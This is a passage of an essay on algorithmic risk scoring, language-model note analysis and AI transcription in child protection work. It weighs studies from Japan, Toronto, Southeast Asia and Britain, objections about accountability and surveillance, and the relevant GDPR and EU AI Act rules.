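The test measured agreement with senior staff, so it can't support a newspaper's report of a 60 percent error rate. The staff may have known how the cases turned out, and nobody checked the scores against later harm to the children. The centres had also chosen the cases to cover different kinds of abuse and different decisions, so the mix was not typical of their work. Still, the staff called the scores too low three times as often as too high, and they could explain why.

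The form had no place for some important facts. A baby had lost a lot of weight through neglect, but not enough to cross the form's threshold. One mother had not known she was pregnant and gave birth in the toilet at home. Staff could record that a child had asked for protection, but not that a child was frightened of a parent. If Ruth had been using this form, she could not have entered her suspicion about Sam and Carl.

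Other questions were too coarse. A light scratch counted the same as a set of old and new bruises, and one minor report years ago counted the same as a run of serious ones. The staff had similar explanations for the scores that were too high, and added that the form gave no credit for things that made a child safer, such as grandparents who could help or close ties with a school. Sam's neighbour, for example, would not have lowered his score.

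The expert panel advising on the test concluded that more training data or a better algorithm would not solve the problem while staff entered cases this way. More questions might have helped, but staff already had nearly a hundred to agree on, sometimes when a child might be in immediate danger. The government postponed the launch. It would not accept even a few dangerous cases with low scores, a standard that no group of workers could meet either. But it had reason to be careful, because inexperienced staff across the country might have trusted the score.

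Kishimoto and Kudo point out that the design dates from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when extracting information from free text was much harder. The government now plans a version that learns from written accounts instead of ticked boxes.

### What language models can read

Language models weaken several older claims about what software can't do. In her note, Ruth wrote about a bolt out of Sam's reach, sleepwalking, tiredness and a dying grandmother. A formula can connect the bolt with the sleepwalking only if it has enough past cases with both. A language model has already learned about both from ordinary text, so it can connect them the first time it processes the note. It could also suggest checking whether Sam's absences fell on Fridays. The claim that software can't account for how one fact changes the meaning of another was fair for a weighted sum of codes, but it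 no longer holds for all software.

However, a model can interpret everything Ruth wrote and still be unable to forecast what will happen. It may have no data on how many children in such homes later come to harm, and its only information about Carl's arrival is the word "quiet".

The Toronto study in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* shows in more detail where a model can go wrong with real notes. The agency worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long and wanted to track their progress. Each family's service plan lists activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers gave a language model one activity and one note at a time and told it to summarise the note and answer yes or no: did the note show work on the activity? One researcher labelled the same 6,031 notes by hand, consulting two colleagues at the agency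 about the doubtful ones.

To compare the two sets of labels they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the shortest cases, the model's labels matched the researcher's on 80.4 percent of the notes. About 50.5 percent would have matched by chance, so κ was 0.60. In cases that lasted about eight months to a year, κ fell to 0.40. The model's main error was marking progress where there was none. In those longer cases, it marked progress in 47 percent of the notes that the researcher considered irrelevant.

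Many of the errors had ordinary causes. When a plan mentioned a "support system", the model counted almost any kind of support as one. It did not connect a hospital's initials or a "Form 1", Ontario's form for a compulsory psychiatric assessment, with mental health treatment. The researchers had also removed people's names, so the model could not distinguish one parent's actions from the other's.

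A current model would probably avoid most of these errors. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, because it could run on local computers without sending families' records elsewhere. Much better models now exist, including some that an agency can run itself. An agency could also leave the names in, or give the model the whole file instead of one note at a time.

A better model would not resolve disagreements over questions the agency itself hasn't settled. In one case, a plan said the agency would help two separated parents work with a family mediator. The parents fought so much that the caseworker ended up arranging the children's visits, and so became the mediator without wanting to. The two colleagues at the agency thought managers might not count this as work on the plan, but that it could count, because caseworkers often go beyond their official duties to build trust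 with a family. The agency hasn't decided whether such work counts.

Some of the same researchers have since turned these labels into a risk score. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, scored 583 Toronto families with the formula

risk = 1 − (notes that show progress / all notes)

A family with 60 notes, 24 of which showed progress, would score 0.6. The study examined how a shortage of help affects who gets it, and found that when an agency can help only a few families, a more accurate ranking widens the gap between groups.

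The score is a seriously flawed measure of danger because a high score may mean only that the plan is out of date. The earlier study found that in the longest cases, notes drifted away from the plan because new problems had overtaken it. For example, a plan might call for a parent to spend time with a child, but the parent is then placed under house arrest somewhere else. The model also tended to detect progress where there was none, which would make the longer cases look safer than they were.

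Practitioners have found better uses for language models than scoring. Tan, Soh and colleagues designed a GPT-4 tool with 27 practitioners at two agencies in Southeast Asia (*Empowering Social Service with AI*, 2025). In May 2024 another 24 practitioners tried it on anonymised files from their recent clients. They could paste in rough notes and ask for a formatted report, an assessment of risks or strengths, or a plan based on a particular therapy.

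Several participants said they could use the reports almost as they stood, though one would have had to correct the tool's misreading of a client's nickname. The assessments were useful mainly as prompts. One worker noticed things "that I should probably look into", and junior staff liked having a plan to start from when they had no training in a method. Some senior staff feared that juniors would stop thinking for themselves, and several participants worried that the least experienced would not recognise bad advice.

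This comes close to the middle position, since the tool suggested possibilities and the worker chose among them. But the sessions lasted an hour at most, and the researchers collected the workers' impressions, so the study can't show whether clients would have been better off.

### Recording what people say

Language models are most commonly used in British social work to produce case records. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, found that 85 local authorities were using AI transcription tools in social care, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Christian charity CARE. The institute interviewed 39 people across 17 local authorities. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that social workers were enthusiastic and many had already saved time, but that the institute considered current approaches to evaluating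 the tools "limited and light-touch".

The summaries and assessments these tools draft can include things that nobody said. CARE reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records. Social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce, but according to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, they disagree widely about how reliable the tools are and what human checking means. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Parker (2026) argues that workers could spend the time saved on the people in their care, but that careless checking could have serious consequences.

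Interviews can show that such errors happen but not how often. Notes that a tired worker writes from memory also contain errors, so the useful comparison would be between those notes and a draft the same worker has checked. An agency could make this comparison by recording some visits and having someone check both versions against the recordings.

Errors in summaries can also follow a pattern. The London School of Economics' *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports that AI-generated summaries of care records could play down women's needs compared with men's. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men, and the summaries were more likely to omit similar needs in women or describe them in milder terms. A worker who checks one summary at a time would hardly notice this, because each may look reasonable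 by itself. Someone has to compare many summaries to see the pattern, as the researchers did.

Transcription also changes what gets left out. A transcript of Ruth's visit would have kept Dee's explanation of the bolt in her own words but missed Sam's silence when Carl came in. Ruth's own note at least included the word "quiet". If she had started from a draft based on the transcript, she would probably have noticed a false statement, since she was there, but she could easily have overlooked an omission. She could reduce this risk by dictating what she had seen before opening the draft.

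Some developers hope software can pick up some of what words leave out. The Japanese panel considered a tool that would detect emotional changes in a recorded voice, to help a supervisor go over an interview with a junior worker. The Nomura researchers thought it technically possible. Panel members were uneasy about analysing parents' emotions at all, and pointed out that social workers sometimes have to say things that make parents angry. One suggestion was to use the tool in staff meetings instead, to see how employees reacted to what their managers said.

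For now, the panel recommended software that transcribes and summarises interviews, because centres spend more time writing records than meeting families. It also hoped that interview records in a standard format would become training data for later systems. If they did, a false warning of suicidal thoughts that nobody corrected would mislead both the next worker to open the file and any model trained on it.

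## Objections that better accuracy would not answer

Suppose an agency had software that always predicted correctly which children would come to serious harm if nobody stepped in. Most complaints about missing context would lose their force, because the software would identify every child in danger without it. Many critics would still object to using the software. No such system will ever exist, but imagining one separates objections about mistakes from other objections.

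### A decision by a person

Dee gets a letter saying that the software predicts Sam will come to harm at home, so he must leave. Even if the forecast is right, she has a grievance, because she is losing her son over something that has not happened yet, and nobody has listened to her or given her a reason she could answer. A legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, links European law on such decisions to human dignity and to protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". The British interviewees who said on principle that people should decide probably meant something like this.

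But Sam is owed something too. If the software is right and a patient, attentive judge is wrong, giving his mother a hearing harms Sam. Agencies mostly use scores at the screening stage, when families get no hearing anyway because the parents usually don't know yet that anyone has called. A person makes the screening decision, but Dee still gets none of the things she missed in the letter. The agency seems to owe her a chance to answer before it does something drastic, which is a much stronger reason to keep software out of removals than out of screening.

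### Someone to answer for it

Kerr (2023), a British social work lecturer, argues in *In defence of human intelligence (and fallibility) in social work* that people must be accountable because they make mistakes. Kerr asks who would be responsible if a worker relied on an app's risk assessment and something went badly wrong. It could be the app's maker, the employer or whoever supplied the information. Kerr expects it to be the social worker, because a regulator or court will not accept "AI told me to do it". The worker would then be blamed for a result they could not check.

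Even with perfect forecasts, someone would have to be accountable, because people would still have to choose which harms count and how much danger justifies taking a child. Developers already make smaller choices of this kind. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found that a "rather arbitrary" threshold for selecting variables could have determined whether a family's mental health diagnoses or past use of benefits made an investigation more likely. The ACLU regards the choice of threshold as a policy decision that looks like a technical one.

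Defenders of software can reply that workers often escape accountability as well. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a child protection worker, a participant in its workshops, who was trained to override a checklist only after weighing a family's strengths against the risks. In practice, the worker overrode it "all the time" to get a more urgent response. An agency can also rerun a formula with one fact changed to see what difference it makes, but it cannot do this with a supervisor's decision.

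That is a real advantage if the agency has the formula and lets outsiders examine it, which was not the case in Bristol or Illinois. An agency that wants this advantage should make a named official responsible for the choice of predicted outcome and cut-off, so that the worker is responsible only for how they used the score.

### A decision made with the family

Ruth and Dee also agreed during the visit that Ruth would see Sam at school on Thursday. Kerr describes decisions in social work as ethical and collaborative, and Carey and Singh argue in *The problem of AI use in social work with children and families* that good practice depends on trust, empathy and communication. A perfect forecast might show that Sam would be safe if Carl moved out, but Dee would still have to decide whether to ask him to go.

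Telling a mother her forecast could make it harder to offer her help. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reports how people reacted to different ways of offering help to a young mother. They approved of offering her services such as home visits. When the offer mentioned that mothers like her had a one in five chance of losing their child, they saw it as a threat, and four in five seemed a bigger threat. They were completely opposed to mentioning a statistical tool. A more accurate number would have been just as threatening.

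The weakness of this argument is that the relationship is so unequal. Dee may have agreed to Thursday partly because she was afraid of what would happen if she refused. A participant in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops called the caseworker "the power holder", and talk of deciding together can hide that power. The argument also hardly applies to a hotline, where the family takes no part in the decision. It is strongest for the work that follows a visit, when a plan will fail unless the parents carry it out.

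### Scoring and surveillance

Forecasts need records, and public agencies have far more records about people who depend on their services. A parent who pays privately for drug treatment may leave no trace in a county's data, while a parent on Medicaid does. Better accuracy could make this worse, since it would give an agency a stronger reason to collect more data and score more families. Carey and Singh also worry that social services will share the data with the police.

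Surveillance can put children at risk if it stops parents from asking for help. One mother told Stapleton and colleagues that after she called a domestic violence hotline, the agency investigated her and removed her child. Another parent said that communities "hide in their struggles". Even a tool that perfectly forecast what would happen to each family could leave children worse off if it made parents less likely to go to a clinic or call a hotline.

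However, American agencies investigated families on a huge scale long before they had scores. Chouldechova cites an estimate that 37.4 percent of American children experience a child protection investigation by the age of 18. A tool that reliably identified families who need no visit would reduce that number. Researchers who measured racial gaps in Allegheny and Colorado did not find that scores had widened them. Dare and Gambrill also fairly point out that the county could already look up these records after a call.

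That reply is much weaker once an agency scores families whom nobody has reported. According to Stapleton and colleagues, a few agencies have begun using predictive models to offer services to such families. Some workshop participants liked the idea of using predictions to direct help with childcare or housing, but others feared that any help connected to the agency would bring more families under its watch.

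### What families say, and where they differ from workers

Most research on these tools has asked workers, rather than families, for their views. Saxena and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their Wisconsin fieldwork and called for studies of families. Two projects have since studied families, and they reached different conclusions.

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. Participants' general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to their discomfort with algorithms. The researchers thought agencies could ease this discomfort by being more open and communicating better. They had worked with an agency, and two of them, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, develop such tools.

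Stapleton and colleagues worked independently of any agency and asked whether anyone should use the tools at all. They ran seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in child protection. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six participants did not trust child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

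Stapleton and colleagues concluded that agencies should not use predictive models. A study of thirty-five volunteers can't settle that, particularly as many came through an organisation that trains parents as advocates. Each project also found roughly what its questions invited. Brown and colleagues asked about particular design choices and got advice on design, while Stapleton and colleagues asked people to imagine alternatives and heard about many. But distrust came up in both, and greater accuracy would do little to reduce it. A parent who thinks an agency punishes families instead of helping them has little reason to welcome a tool that helps it choose families more precisely.

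Workers and parents in the later workshops agreed more than the researchers had expected, but they had different worries about the tools. Workers feared that if they disagreed with a score and a child died, managers would point out that the tool had warned them. Parents feared the investigation itself. One said that besides fighting the agency, "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". Some participants wanted to use the data to evaluate agencies, workers and the people who make reports, rather than families. The head of a private agency, who had been in foster care, said that six open cases on a family showed six times when the agency had failed to help.

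The most surprising disagreement was over whether to keep the child protection system. In one workshop, all four participants worked in child protection and agreed that the best solution would be to abolish it, though two would have kept the predictive tools. Several parents who were very critical of the system wanted a much smaller, reformed one.

Children are largely missing from this evidence. Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18, and their participants included one former foster child and one adoptee. Someone whom an agency failed to protect might care less about who made the decision than about whether it was right.

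### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2016/679) comes closest to a legal right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by national or EU law. Under the first two, a person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them. A government could therefore authorise fully automated decisions in social work if it protected people in other ways.

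Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and hardly any tool in social work decides alone. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the scores counted as profiling because they predicted one person's behaviour from that of people with similar characteristics. The court also held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, having a supervisor approve whatever a score suggests might not satisfy Article 22.

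The UK Parliament passed a replacement in 2025, which had not fully taken effect by late January 2026. Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, a decision will count as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Agencies will be freer to automate, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter conditions will apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which social work files nearly always contain.

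The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including helping public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that decides who should get scarce home-care hours first. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with it, along with assessing risks and making sure that the system is accurate. The draft is more lenient towards software that transcribes and summarises a conversation, provided the case handler was present and can check the summary. But checking one summary at a time would not reveal a pattern such as women's needs being played down.

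It is less clear whether the Act covers the screening of referrals. An investigation is not a benefit that people apply for, and the Act's entry on predicting who will become a victim of crime applies only to law enforcement.

Agencies also have plenty of time to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

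The Act's ban on "social scoring", which already applies, addresses a concern close to the surveillance objection. The banned practices include using people's social behaviour over time to treat them unfavourably in an unrelated context. The Commission does not intend the ban to affect lawful, proportionate evaluations for a specific purpose. A European agency that wanted to copy Allegheny would have to show that jail and benefit records are related closely enough to a child's safety.

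None of these laws applies to American agencies, which have used risk scores the most.

### Knowledge or authority

Outsiders can't easily check knowledge that a profession's members can't put into words. An appeal to tacit knowledge may be sincere and correct, but it also protects workers' discretion and status from managers, software and parents. In Stapleton and colleagues' workshops, one worker said that a good social worker already knows which cases are high risk. The Colorado teams criticised only the scores they disagreed with, which would make sense if they were partly defending their authority.

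Other evidence suggests that workers are not objecting to protect their own status and freedom. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* reports that the people Brown and colleagues consulted also worried that algorithms lacked contextual understanding, and these people included families, who had no professional status to protect. Several of the child protection workers in the later workshops asked for closer supervision, team decisions or data to evaluate their own colleagues, all of which would reduce a worker's freedom. Even if workers' objections do serve their own interests, they can still be valid.

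An agency could test whether workers object to missing context by showing them the same recommendation, based on the same file, and attributing it to software in some cases and to an experienced colleague in others. The colleague has not met the family either, so workers worried about missing context should be equally cautious about both. If they defer to the colleague and dismiss the software, something other than missing context is bothering them.

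Workers' reactions to checks on their overrides are harder to interpret. A worker with excellent judgement could still have reason to refuse a count of how often their exceptions turned out well, because some of the Allegheny workers feared that managers would use such figures against them. The agency would need to promise that nobody could be disciplined over the results.

The most revealing test would be whether workers support giving parents a say, since parents know more about their family's context than any worker does. An agency could let Dee read Ruth's note, correct it and add what Ruth left out, and could require a supervisor to reconsider the decision if Dee's account conflicted with the note. This would bring more context into the decision, so a worker who objects to software because it leaves out context, but also opposes this change, is probably defending the authority to decide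 which context counts.
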